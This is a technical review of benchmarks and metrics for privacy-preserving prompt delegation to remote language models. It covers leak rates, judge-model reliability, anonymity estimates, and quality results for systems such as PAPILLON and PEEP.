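The weights are hard to choose. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared the views of 677 people and 13 language models on how private various texts were. The people generally agreed little with one another, but the models estimated the average human view well. A benchmark could base its weights on that average, though they would be wrong for many individuals. For example, someone hiding from a violent former partner may care more about the name of a city than about any diagnosis.

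Reporting a separate leak rate for each type of detail avoids this choice, because readers can decide which types matter to them. Ramírez and colleagues report that their fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B leaked 12 per cent of protected details about religion, 7 per cent of those about health, and no email addresses or credit card numbers. But the rarest types are often the most sensitive, and their leak rates are based on few queries. Only 22 of PEEP's 15,282 queries contain a credit card number, and about 30 per cent of the dataset is reserved for testing. Since the random profiles protect such a number only half the time, the zero leak rate for credit cards is probably based on three or four queries.

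## Measuring what can still be inferred from the rewritten prompt

A rewritten prompt can omit every listed detail and still reveal something private. The remaining facts may together identify the user or imply a fact that the system removed. For example, the rewritten leave request names nobody, but it asks for four weeks off from 3 March for gynaecological surgery, so the writer is probably a woman. A colleague who remembered which woman was away for those four weeks would know who wrote the request and why she was away.

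A combination of ordinary facts can identify a person. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a set of messages for testing privacy software, cites two well-known estimates of how many Americans have a unique combination of postcode, gender and date of birth: 87 per cent, based on the 1990 census, and 63 per cent, based on the 2000 census.

### Asking a judge model for four kinds of leak

Huang and colleagues ran a second evaluation on DelegateCI-Bench to catch leaks that their automatic test of words and meanings might miss. GPT-4o-mini received the original query, the rewritten prompt, and the lists of needed and unneeded details. It labelled each leak it found as one of four types:

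- **Direct:** the prompt repeats a sensitive detail word for word, or nearly so.
- **Paraphrased:** the prompt gives the same detail in other words, in translation or as an abbreviation.
- **Inferred:** the prompt doesn't state the detail, but a reader could work it out from common knowledge.
- **Combined:** several harmless facts together point to a small, identifiable group.

In the leave request, "gynaecological surgery" might count as a paraphrased or inferred leak, and the surgery and dates together might count as a combined leak. The table shows the percentage of rewritten prompts with each type of leak.

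| System | Direct | Paraphrased | Inferred | Combined | At least one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 51.8 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 34.6 | 86.2 | 12.2 |
| Li and colleagues' 2024 system | 15.8 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 50.8 | 76.4 | 7.2 |
| Ngong and colleagues' method | 21.0 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 39.2 | 70.4 | 6.9 |
| Huang and colleagues' rewriter | 23.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 39.6 | 68.4 | 4.2 |

The judge found a leak in 68.4 per cent of prompts from the researchers' own rewriter, compared with 8.0 per cent of general queries and 4.2 per cent of medical ones on the automatic test.

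Much of the gap comes from combined leaks, which the automatic test can't detect because it checks one detail at a time. But the figures in the table imply that 29 to 33 per cent of the rewriter's prompts had some other type of leak, still more than three times the higher automatic rate.

Some of these were probably details that the task needed, since the judge's instructions describe the list of unneeded details as only "weak hints". A good rewrite of the question about a father's schizophrenia has to mention the illness, but the judge might still label that a direct leak. The rewriter kept 60 per cent of the needed details in general queries and 71 per cent in medical ones, so the judge could have flagged many of them.

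Training probably widened the gap. Huang and colleagues had rewarded the rewriter for passing the automatic test, which may have taught it to avoid what that test detects rather than to hide information in general. The judge's results fit this explanation, since they put the rewriter about level with Ngong and colleagues' method, which involves no training. The paper says that the rewriter has the lowest combined rate of direct and paraphrased leaks, but its rate in the table is 25.2 per cent, against 20.0 for Li and colleagues' system.

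The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have been too sensitive. It was instructed to report combined leaks only when they created a meaningful risk of identification, yet it reported them in 35 to 51 per cent of prompts, and Huang and colleagues describe no human check of these labels. Other evidence doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is unusually sensitive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, 13 models gave a set of texts an average privacy rating of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 2.4 from people, but GPT-4o-mini's average was only 2.2. However, rating a whole text is a different task from searching it for four kinds of fault, and a model given a list of faults may be more likely to report some.

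Small differences between the systems mean little. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts judged, but every figure for three of the systems is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with a sample of 500. A sample of that size would give the 68.4 per cent figure a margin of error of about four points either way. The row for Ngong and colleagues' method also contains an error: its four types of leak add up to 70.1 per cent, but the total can't be lower than the 70.4 per cent of prompts with at least one leak. The rewriter's true leak rate probably lies between the automatic result and the judge's, and people would have to check a few hundred prompts to narrow that range.

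### Linking a text to outside facts

Someone who sees a sanitised text may already know something about the person in it. For example, an acquaintance might recognise a few facts in leaked chat logs. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues based a test on this possibility in *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025).

A language model splits each original text into single claims, such as "a woman recently lost her job". Three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded, represent what the attacker already knows. A search program finds the sanitised record that best matches them. The same language model then compares that record with the original, claim by claim, on a three-point scale from identical information to an unsupported claim. The average becomes a privacy score from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is).

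Xin and colleagues applied the test to WildChat conversations and to medical case questions from the US medical licensing exam, although the paper calls these questions medical notes.

| Treatment of the text | Privacy score, medical | Privacy score, WildChat | Correct record found, medical | Correct record found, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 92% | 97% |
| Microsoft Azure's PII remover | 0.26 | 0.26 | 79% | 82% |
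| Removing or generalising sensitive phrases | 0.55 | 0.29 | 55% | 82% |
| Sanitising and paraphrasing with a language model | 0.33 | 0.38 | 70% | 74% |
| Repeatedly removing what a model can infer | 0.53 | 0.46 | 54% | 65% |

The paper's best-known result is that Azure's tool leaves 74 per cent of the information exposed, calculated as 1 minus its score of 0.26. Unaltered text scores 0.15 rather than 0, partly because the search sometimes picks the wrong record. Relative to that baseline, Azure's tool removed about 13 per cent of what the attacker could otherwise recover.

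However, the 74 per cent covers all information, not just private details, so a normal lung examination counts as much as drug use. In delegation, the remote model would need many of these facts, so even a perfect rewriter would score well below 1. The test is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much private information leaks.

Scoring by a language model is better than counting shared words. A measure of word overlap gave the unaltered medical cases a privacy score of 0.71, because the attacker's claims used different words from the record. The model's scores also agreed well with those of three of the researchers, who marked 580 claims without seeing its output. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the correlation, 0.92 and 0.95.

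Sanitising and paraphrasing with a language model is the closest of these methods to delegation, and the search still found the right WildChat record 74 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates the risk to a delegated prompt, because the attacker in the test knows that the person's record is in the collection, and a large provider's logs would contain far more records to confuse it with.

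Xin and colleagues raised the scores to about 0.9 by generating synthetic records under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the output can reveal about any one person. But a model that used those records answered at most 42 per cent of the exam questions correctly, compared with 44 per cent when it had no patient information.

### Inferring facts about each person

An anonymised text can protect one person better than another. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored each person separately in a benchmark of court judgments and synthetic online posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each anonymised text, listed the people in it and inferred up to 15 kinds of information about them, such as age, location and occupation. A correct inference earned one point, and a partly correct one, such as "California" for "Los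 Angeles", earned half.

Protection rate = 1 − (points for inferences) / (number of details in the original)

Software that tags and masks identifiers hid 99.7 per cent of the direct identifiers in the court judgments, but the model could still infer two-thirds of the personal details, giving a protection rate of 33 per cent. *RAT-Bench* (2026), another anonymisation benchmark, likewise argues for measuring the risk that remains after anonymisation from both direct and indirect identifiers.

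The same software reached a protection rate of 60 per cent on the online posts. The judgments average about 3,900 characters and the posts 260, and longer texts contain more clues. PUPA's queries fall in between, at about 1,400 characters, so the result for court judgments probably understates how well most rewritten prompts are protected.

Oh and colleagues also tested a method that concentrates on one main person. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the court judgments, the method protected 47 per cent of that person's details but only 36 per cent of the details of everyone in the text. In the posts, it protected a larger share of everyone's details than of the main person's. Changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others", for example, protected Lisa as well as the writer. A system for delegation could therefore protect the user well and a sister or manager badly, and a single leak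 rate would not show the difference.

### Estimating how many people fit the description

Another approach is to estimate how many people a text could be about. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, call this number *k*. If *n* is the size of a population and *p* is the probability that a random member has all the traits in the text, then:

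k = n × p

Few statistics exist for unusual combinations of traits, so a language model breaks *p* into parts that are easier to estimate:

p = P(trait 1) × P(trait 2, given trait 1) × P(trait 3, given traits 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a prompt describes a woman who works in freight in a city of 400,000 people. If 2 per cent of residents work in freight and 30 per cent of those workers are women, *k*, the number of people who fit the description, is 400,000 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 2,400. The calculation uses the share of women among freight workers rather than among all residents because traits often occur together. For example, social anxiety is more common among autistic people, so multiplying the two overall rates would underestimate how many people have both.

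Zheng and colleagues had annotators work out *k* from published statistics for 220 Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. On the test items, 73 per cent of the method's estimates were within a factor of five of the annotators' figures. An estimate of 1,000, for example, counts as correct if the annotators' figure is between 200 and 5,000. If *k* is 1, someone who already knew the circumstances, such as a close friend, might be able to name the writer, but that doesn't mean anyone on the internet could.

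In August 2026, Li, Yu and Hirschberg applied a cheaper version to delegation. GPT-5-mini extracts the traits of anyone in the rewritten prompt, keeping only those that official statistics cover. It puts them in order and estimates the population and percentages from what it learned in training. If there is too little information for an estimate, the program uses a population of 400 million English speakers. It then converts *k* into a score:

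Anonymity score = 100 × log(k) / log(400,000,000)

A *k* of 1 scores 0, a *k* of 1,000 scores 35, and a *k* of 100,000 scores 58. Without the logarithm, all three would score close to 0 because they are so small compared with 400 million.

The researchers tested six local models on PUPA's 237 comparison queries, before and after automatically tuning the prompts that tell the models how to rewrite. The tuning rewarded good answers and high anonymity but did not factor in how many listed details leaked.

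| Local model | Details leaked, before → after (%) | Anonymity score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.5 → 33.3 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 → 35.8 | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.0 → 62.1 | 93.9 → 94.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.4 → 63.0 | 95.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.1 → 66.5 | 93.7 → 89.4 |

The two measures give very different results. Leakage ranged from 11 to 67 per cent, while most anonymity scores stayed close to 95. Qwen 2.5 7B's leakage nearly doubled, but its anonymity score fell by only four points. Before tuning, Llama 3.2 1B leaked fewer details than the smallest Qwen model but scored 21 points lower on anonymity.

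Li, Yu and Hirschberg suggest that many rewritten prompts contained nothing the estimator could use, so it defaulted to 400 million. They did not measure how often this happened. Another likely cause is that the instructions for extracting traits exclude full addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers. A prompt whose only personal information was a phone number would get an anonymity score of 100, even though the number might belong to one person. The score can therefore supplement a count of leaked details but can't replace it.

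Averages can also hide the worst cases. An average of 95 could mean that nine prompts in ten score 100 and the tenth scores 50. A score of 50 corresponds to a group of 20,000 people. Reporting the share of prompts that fall below a chosen value of *k* would be more informative.

As a basic check, the researchers compared *k* with the number of private details in each original query and found a correlation of −0.40. They acknowledge that some negative relationship was inevitable, since each extra trait can only shrink the group, and that they haven't calibrated the estimates against real population statistics. The score also doesn't reflect how sensitive a fact is. Millions of women have endometriosis, so mentioning it leaves a large group, but a query sent from a named account still links the condition to the user.

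### Finding groups of harmless-looking clues

The most direct test of combined clues is *QuasiLeak-Bench*, which contains 5,000 synthetic messages to recipients such as landlords, banks and doctors. In one example, a guest asks an accommodation provider for a fridge that stays cold, carbohydrate counts for the food, and a juice box by the bed. Each request reveals little alone, but together they suggest diabetes. The software under test receives the message, the sender's true profile, and a policy specifying which of eight attributes to keep, hide or treat as unimportant. It must find each group of clues that reveals an attribute the sender wants to hide, and name that attribute.

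The researchers built groups of two to four clues before writing the messages. A verifier model rated how far each clue, and each full group, moved it from a chance guess (0) towards certainty (1). Every clue had to score below 0.45 alone, and the full group had to score at least 0.50. The median score for a single clue was 0.24, well below the limit. The final dataset has 9,099 groups, along with decoys that resemble clues but reveal nothing true about the sender.

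The researchers tested whether other models could infer the hidden attribute by giving 500 of the groups to three models from families not used to build the dataset. These models guessed the attribute correctly for 67 to 71 per cent of the groups, compared with about 20 per cent by chance. Most groups therefore reveal the attribute as intended, though a substantial minority may depend on the verifier's own associations.

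The main score is an F1 out of 100. A detector gets full credit for a group only if it finds every clue and names the right attribute, and it loses points for flagging information that the sender wants to share.

| Detector | Messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5,000 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5,000 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, the best local model of up to 14 billion parameters | 5,000 | 24.2 |
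| Best existing privacy detector | 5,000 | 6.2 |
| Presidio | 5,000 | 0.0 |
| People without help | 200 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 on the same messages | 200 | 60.1 |
| People who saw Claude Opus 5's answer | 200 | 53.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, before training on the task | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, after training on the task | 1,000 | 79.8 |

Presidio's score of zero is unsurprising because it looks for names and numbers, and these messages contain other kinds of clues. More strikingly, the four human reviewers missed most of the groups, even though they were among the benchmark's authors and did research in language processing or privacy. Ordinary users checking a prompt before sending it would probably do no better. This also complicates using people to check a judge model, since they may reject a combined leak because they failed to notice it.

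Without training, the small models that a user could run locally would protect poorly against this kind of leak. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score above GPT-5.6 Sol's 75.6 on the same 1,000 messages, but the training and test messages came from the same generator. At least one of two judge models rated about half of the messages as unnaturally written, and more often where the clues were densest, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognize how planted clues are worded. The researchers also searched 700 documents by real authors and found 104 candidate groups, only 20 of which passed their quality check outright.

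*QuasiLeak-Bench* tests whether software can find the clues, but not how it handles them. Handling them may be harder for a rewriter, because the clues are often what the user is asking for. The guest has to ask for a cold fridge and a juice box to get them. The dates in the leave request could identify the writer to a colleague, but she needs her manager to approve them.

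## Scoring the quality of the final answer

PUPA, PEEP and the general part of DelegateCI-Bench use a judge model to compare the system's answer with a reference answer to the same query, because a task such as writing a letter asking for four weeks' leave has no single correct answer. The quality rate is the share of queries on which the judge rates the system's answer at least as good as the reference.

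### Comparing two answers in both orders

Judge models sometimes prefer an answer because of its position, for example because it comes first. Li and colleagues therefore run the judge twice on each query and swap the two answers the second time. Each time, the judge has to decide whether the first answer is at least as good as the second. There are four possible results:

| Is the system's answer at least as good as the reference? | Is the reference at least as good as the system's answer? | Score |
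|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |

The judge compares the system's answer with the reference in both orders, and the system fails only if the judge prefers the reference both times. If the judge says both times that the first answer is at least as good as the second, the answers may be equally good, or the judge may favour whichever comes first. If it says no both times, it contradicts itself, because one of any two answers must be at least as good as the other. Li and colleagues treat both results as ties and count them as successes, and Huang and colleagues use the same method for their general queries.

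Ramírez and colleagues also count ties as successes, because without a protective system the user would have sent the query unchanged. An answer that matches the remote model's therefore shows that protecting privacy did not reduce quality. This reasoning makes sense for real ties, which were common in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

The trouble is that the rule also rewards an erratic judge. If *t* is the share of verdicts that depend only on the order of the answers, and *w* is the share of the remaining comparisons that the system wins, then:

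Quality rate = t + (1 − t) × w

Suppose 30 per cent of verdicts depend only on order and the system wins half of the rest. Its quality rate is 30 + 35 = 65 per cent, although it is no better than the reference. The table shows how the rate changes with the judge:

| Verdicts that depend only on order | Rate if the system wins half of the rest | Rate if it wins a fifth of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% |
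| 30% | 65% | 44% |
| 60% | 80% | 68% |

A clearly inferior system can score higher with a poor judge (68 per cent) than an evenly matched system does with a better judge (65 per cent). A judge that decided every verdict by coin toss would give any system about 75 per cent. The scoring program also counts any reply from the judge that doesn't start with "yes" as a no, so two garbled replies would count as a success.

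The quality rate is safer to read as a measure of failures. A rate of 85 per cent means the judge preferred the reference in both orders on 15 per cent of queries. It doesn't show how many of the other answers were better, equally good or hard for the judge to compare. The main results for all three benchmarks combine wins and ties, so readers can't work out how much of a score comes from the tie rule.

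### What the system's answer has to match

PUPA's reference answer is the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 reply. PEEP's is the remote model's answer to the unedited query, and in the main experiments that model was GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues also use GPT-4o's answer to the unedited query.

Quality rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, even when the reference comes from the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, answering alone, had a quality rate of 81.5 per cent on PUPA, 44.3 per cent on PEEP and 87.2 per cent on DelegateCI-Bench's general queries. PEEP's many languages may explain part of the gap between the last two figures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judges also differed in how often they produced ties.

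PUPA's reference answers are fixed, so newer models should match them more easily, and some were poor to begin with. One user wanted a script for a cold call and supplied what seems to be their own name, Demone Johnson, and their company's, but in the reference the caller asks to speak to Mr Johnson. Another user wanted to reword an email that recommended collecting some equipment by Uber and gave packing it for a courier as the alternative. The reference recommends the Uber but also arranges the courier.

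The system that Li and colleagues tested still failed on the second query. It rewrote the prompt as a question about ways to ship sensitive electronics, then produced an email recommending a carrier such as FedEx or UPS, which reversed the user's advice. The judge gave the email 0 for quality, although the leak score was also 0, a perfect result for privacy.

Researchers who use PEEP or DelegateCI-Bench can generate new references whenever they change the remote model. This keeps the references current but makes scores harder to compare over time. A better remote model improves both the reference and the answer that the system builds from the model's reply, so the quality rate could fall even as users get better answers.

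### How often people agree with the judge

Li and colleagues tested their quality judge on 50 pairs of answers to English queries from PUPA. Each pair contained an answer by Llama 3 8B and the original reply from ChatGPT or GPT-4. For each pair, five or seven people recruited through Prolific chose the better answer or called a tie.

| Judge's verdict on Llama's answer | Pairs | Majority of people agreed |
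|---|---|---|
| Worse than the reference | 24 | 70.8% |
| At least as good | 26 | 65.4% |

These percentages correspond to 17 pairs in each row, or 34 of the 50 overall. Random verdicts would have matched people's on about half of the pairs. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 54 to 79 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the check establishes the metric's "general validity", which seems too strong given that people disagreed with the judge on nearly a third of the pairs.

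Errors like these make small differences between systems very hard to interpret. People accepted 65 per cent of the answers that the judge passed and would also have accepted up to 29 per cent of those it failed. If the same proportions held for other systems, a ten-point gap in quality rate would mean a gap of less than four points in people's verdicts. A two-point lead on PUPA's 237 comparison queries is about five queries, and people would probably disagree with the judge on far more than that.

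Large gaps are more trustworthy because random errors tend to shrink a difference rather than create one, so the 11-point drop that Li and colleagues found after redacting queries is probably real. But a judge can also consistently score longer or livelier answers higher, which favours some systems over others.

Li and colleagues' automatically tuned prompts suggest this may have happened. Before tuning, the local model's instructions for writing the final answer were to be a helpful assistant and respond to the user. The tuned version for Llama 3.1 8B calls for creativity, emotional resonance and an answer that will "surprise the user with insightful perspectives", which few people want in a leave request. Another model proposed the candidate wordings, so the style may not come from the judge alone, but this version was chosen partly because the judge scored its answers well.

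Ramírez and colleagues use the same judge prompts for PEEP, but the human check covered only English, so it provides no evidence about the 45 per cent of PEEP's queries in other languages.

### How users rate helpfulness and privacy

In a study published at ACL in July 2026, Wu and colleagues asked people to rate responses one at a time instead of comparing pairs. Their 90 scenarios come from PrivacyLens, which tests what a model's output reveals, so the study has no rewritten prompts and no split between a local and a remote model.

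GPT-5 was instructed to protect privacy and wrote one response to each scenario. The 94 participants, all in the United States, each rated five scenarios, and every response had at least five raters. Participants said whether the response completed the task, how helpful it was and whether they would use it. Four more questions covered privacy, including how sensitive the information was and whether the response respected privacy norms and the participant's own preferences. Five models then answered the same questions five times each.

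People often disagreed about the same response, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's scores were highly consistent across runs (0.88 to 0.98), and scores from the five models were fairly consistent with one another (0.78). All the human raters gave the same helpfulness score in 6 per cent of scenarios, while Qwen 3 gave the same score in all five runs in 99 per cent.

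The next table shows how closely each model's average ratings followed people's, as rank correlations.

| Judge model | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| All five together | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The range of 0.24 to 0.68 in Wu and colleagues' text leaves out Mistral's 0.07 for privacy, which was not statistically significant. Three of the models followed average opinion on privacy moderately well, but none came close to that on helpfulness, which matters more for scoring final answers.

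The correlations for helpfulness are low partly because people found the response helpful in 87 per cent of their ratings, which left even a capable judge few real differences to detect. An average of five conflicting opinions is also an unreliable standard to measure a judge against. The low correlations therefore don't show that a judge model would miss an obviously bad letter.

In one scenario, a woman called Emily asked for job-hunting tips, and GPT-5's reply described a friend's upcoming interview instead. Four of the five participants noticed that it hadn't answered her, but all five judge models rated the reply helpful in all 25 runs, with the explanation that it "directly addresses" the task. Running a judge more often or adding more judges would not have caught this mistake.

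A reference answer might have helped because it would have contained actual tips for comparison. The two-order method could therefore be more reliable than the ratings Wu and colleagues tested. But people and the judge agreed on only about two-thirds of PUPA's pairs, so any advantage is probably modest.

### Correct answers, similarity and grades

DelegateCI-Bench's medical questions have verified answers, so Huang and colleagues measure the share on which the system chooses the correct option. GPT-4o scored 79.5 per cent on the unedited questions. This scoring method has no ties or order effects, and a wrong diagnosis counts as wrong however well the answer is written.

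The final answer can be correct even if the rewritten prompt left out the decisive symptom, because the local model writes that answer and can see the original question. It may already know the answer or guess correctly. Accuracy therefore has to be compared with the local-only baseline. Accuracy also suits few everyday requests, since they seldom have a single correct answer.

Huang and colleagues average medical accuracy with the general quality rate, although the two measure different things. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the local model, the local-only baseline and the three delegation methods scored between 89.9 and 96.0 per cent on the general queries. They scored between 47.3 and 62.0 per cent on the medical questions, so the medical results largely determined the average. Ngong and colleagues' method had the best general score of the four but came third overall.

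PII-Bench's utility score combines text similarity with a rating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shen and colleagues measure the similarity with BGE-M3, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Claude rates, from 1 to 10, how well the answer serves the question's purpose. The paper gives no formula for combining the two measures.

A ten-point scale can distinguish a slightly clumsy letter from a useless one, whereas the two-order comparison counts both as failures. Similarity is a less reliable measure of quality. A letter requesting leave from 13 March would probably look almost identical to one with the correct date, while a better letter in a different style would lose points. Shen and colleagues also randomize the order of the answers instead of rating both orders, which evens out position effects across many items but can leave any single rating biased.

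### Combining privacy and quality in one number

A single score makes it easy to rank systems, but it requires a decision about how much privacy an improvement in quality is worth. Shen and colleagues calculate a balanced score from privacy *P* and utility *U*:

Balanced score = αP + (1 − α)U

The equal-weight average in their masking test sets α to 0.5. Li and colleagues use a combined score only for tuning their system's prompts:

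Tuning score = (quality − leak + well-formed) / 2

The last term is 1 if the rewritten prompt is a proper prompt and 0 if it isn't, for example because it starts with unnecessary commentary. For any proper prompt, the formula is the average of quality and 1 − leak, so it makes the same trade as the balanced score. For the leave request, with PUPA's four protected names, it gives:

| Result | Quality | Leak | Tuning score |
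|---|---|---|---|
| Good letter, no names sent | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Good letter, one name sent | 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Good letter, all four names sent | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Poor letter, no names sent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A simple average gives the same score to a system that protects nothing and one that protects everything but writes a useless letter. It also penalizes leaks lightly. Turning one poor letter into a good one adds 0.5, while leaking one of four names subtracts 0.125, so tuning can raise the score through a change that improves one letter and leaks a name in each of three other queries. After Li and colleagues tuned the prompts for Llama 3.2 1B, its quality rate rose by 16.8 points and its leak score by 11.5. This would raise the average, but many users would not consider it progress.

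Huang and colleagues trained their rewriter with a reward that does not let usefulness offset a leak. Any detected leak sets the reward to −1. Otherwise, the reward rises with the share of needed details the prompt keeps and falls if the prompt is too long. This is a sensible way to discourage leaks in training, but a published score calculated this way would penalize a leaked city as much as a leaked medical history.

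*Profile-DP* (2026) uses 500 PEEP queries to test methods that add random noise to limit what the released text reveals about a person. It combines three leak measures into a "Privacy Composite" and scores the loss of answer quality separately. The results show how both scores change as the privacy setting becomes stricter, so readers can choose the balance they want.

Reporting leakage and quality separately is safer than reporting only their average, because readers can calculate the average themselves but can't recover the two figures from it. The two rates still don't show how often a system succeeds at both on the same query. If 80 per cent of queries leak nothing and 80 per cent get a good answer, the share with both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent.

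Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to search rewritten prompts for four kinds of leak and to score each prompt from 0 to 1 for usefulness and for the risk of identifying someone. High usefulness was combined with low risk in 11.2 per cent of the prompts from their own rewriter and 14.8 per cent of those from Presidio. However, 9.0 per cent of Presidio's prompts had low usefulness and high risk, compared with 3.6 per cent of the rewriter's. An average would hide the fact that Presidio produced more of both the best and the worst prompts.

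## What tested systems leak and how good their answers are

On all three benchmarks, systems that rewrite queries leaked far less than the unedited queries would have. It is less clear that their answers were better than those the local model could have written alone, without sending anything out. The gain on PUPA is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it is larger on PEEP and DelegateCI-Bench, especially for systems trained on the benchmarks' own labels.

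### PAPILLON on PUPA

In PAPILLON, the system Li and colleagues built, the local model writes the prompt for the remote model, then combines the reply with the original query to write the final answer. The local model is an ordinary model given a set of instructions for each step. Li and colleagues tuned these instructions automatically but left the model unchanged.

The table shows their 2024 results on PUPA's 237 comparison queries, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one.

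| System | Quality rate (%) | Details leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unedited query | 88.2 | 100 |
| PAPILLON, after tuning | 85.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, redacted query | 77.2 | 0 |
| PAPILLON, before tuning | 71.8 | 17.4 |

After tuning, PAPILLON's answers scored within three points of those from the unprotected query. Before tuning, they scored nearly ten points below the local model's own answers, and the system still leaked about a sixth of the personal details, so users would have been better off using the local model alone.

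The other five local models leaked between 12 and 39 per cent of the details after tuning. Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) almost matched Llama 3.1 8B on quality, at 85.3 per cent, but leaked 27.4 per cent of the details. It hid people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names, and it was worse at protecting details in text that wasn't about the user, such as a passage to translate. Li and colleagues give a local-only baseline for Llama 3.1 8B but not for the other five, so it is unclear whether delegation helped those models.

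They also kept the tuned local model and its rewritten prompts fixed while changing the remote model:

| Remote model | Alone, unedited query (%) | In PAPILLON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.0 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.3 | 83.8 |

The remote models' own scores vary by nearly 27 points, but PAPILLON's vary by less than four. Even with GPT-3.5-turbo, which did much worse than the local model, PAPILLON scored slightly above the local-only baseline. The quality of the final answer therefore seems to depend mostly on the local model. Some of PAPILLON's gain over that baseline may come from the tuned instructions for writing the final answer, which the baseline apparently didn't use. A fairer baseline would give the local model the same tuned instructions without a reply from the remote model.

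Delegation raised the cost of running GPT-4o-mini on all 237 queries only slightly, from 6.3 to 7.6 US cents. The cost rose because the remote model's replies were longer, even though the prompts were shorter.

### Whether a four-point gain could be chance

PAPILLON's advantage over its local model is 4.0 points, or nine or ten queries out of 237. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be:

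√(0.855 × 0.145 / 237 + 0.815 × 0.185 / 237) = 0.034

The gain is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, the 2.7 points by which PAPILLON trails the unprotected query could also be chance, but the 11-point drop after redaction is more than three standard errors.

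The samples aren't independent, because both systems answered the same queries. A better test would ignore the queries on which they had the same result and count the rest. Suppose PAPILLON alone succeeded on 12 queries and the local model alone succeeded on three. The difference would be 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. If the counts were 27 and 18, the net gain would still be nine queries, but only 1.3 standard errors. The published percentages fit either case, so we would need the results for each query to settle the question.

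In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) automatically revised the rewriting instructions for two models and tested them on 38 PUPA queries.

| Model that rewrote the query | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Queries gained | Queries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3 | 65.8 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.7 | 71.1 | 10 | 0 |

Ten results changed for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, seven improved and three got worse. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the model's ten-point gain is weak evidence. All ten changes for GPT-4.1 mini were improvements. By chance, all ten changes would go the same way only about once in 500 times, so the evidence for that gain is strong. Some results also changed when Mitra and Mahmud reran tests with the same instructions.

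Their definition of success is lenient about privacy. A query passes if the average of its quality score and 1 minus the share of details leaked is at least 0.7, so a perfect answer passes even if 60 per cent of the details leak. A good leave letter would pass even if two of the four names in the prompt leaked.

A larger test set would also help. Li and colleagues reserved 664 queries for tuning but used only 300 of them. Adding the other 364 to the test set would have more than doubled its size, although they cover a different mix of topics.

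### Results on PEEP

PEEP's test set has about 4,600 queries, so it provides stronger evidence that delegation improves answers. The table gives results from the October 2025 version of the paper, with GPT-4o as the remote model. The instructions for the untrained models included three worked examples.

| Local model | Quality alone (%) | Quality with delegation (%) | Protected details leaked (%) |
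|---|---|---|---|
| None (Presidio) | – | 51.0 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 40.0 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | – | 63.6 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.6 | 44.5 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | – | 62.3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 52.9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | – | 68.0 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.8 | 58.9 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 | 66.6 | 12 |

In this test, Presidio replaced the details it found with placeholders, and software put the originals back into GPT-4o's reply. Presidio leaked at least three times as many protected details as most of the other systems. But the answers produced with it were better than those of the untrained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, even when those models could use GPT-4o's reply. A weak local model can therefore make the final answer worse, either by distorting the query or by merging the reply badly.

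Delegation without training improved quality by 6 to 9 points for every model except the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, which gained 1.7 points. With this many queries, only the larger gains are well beyond sampling error.

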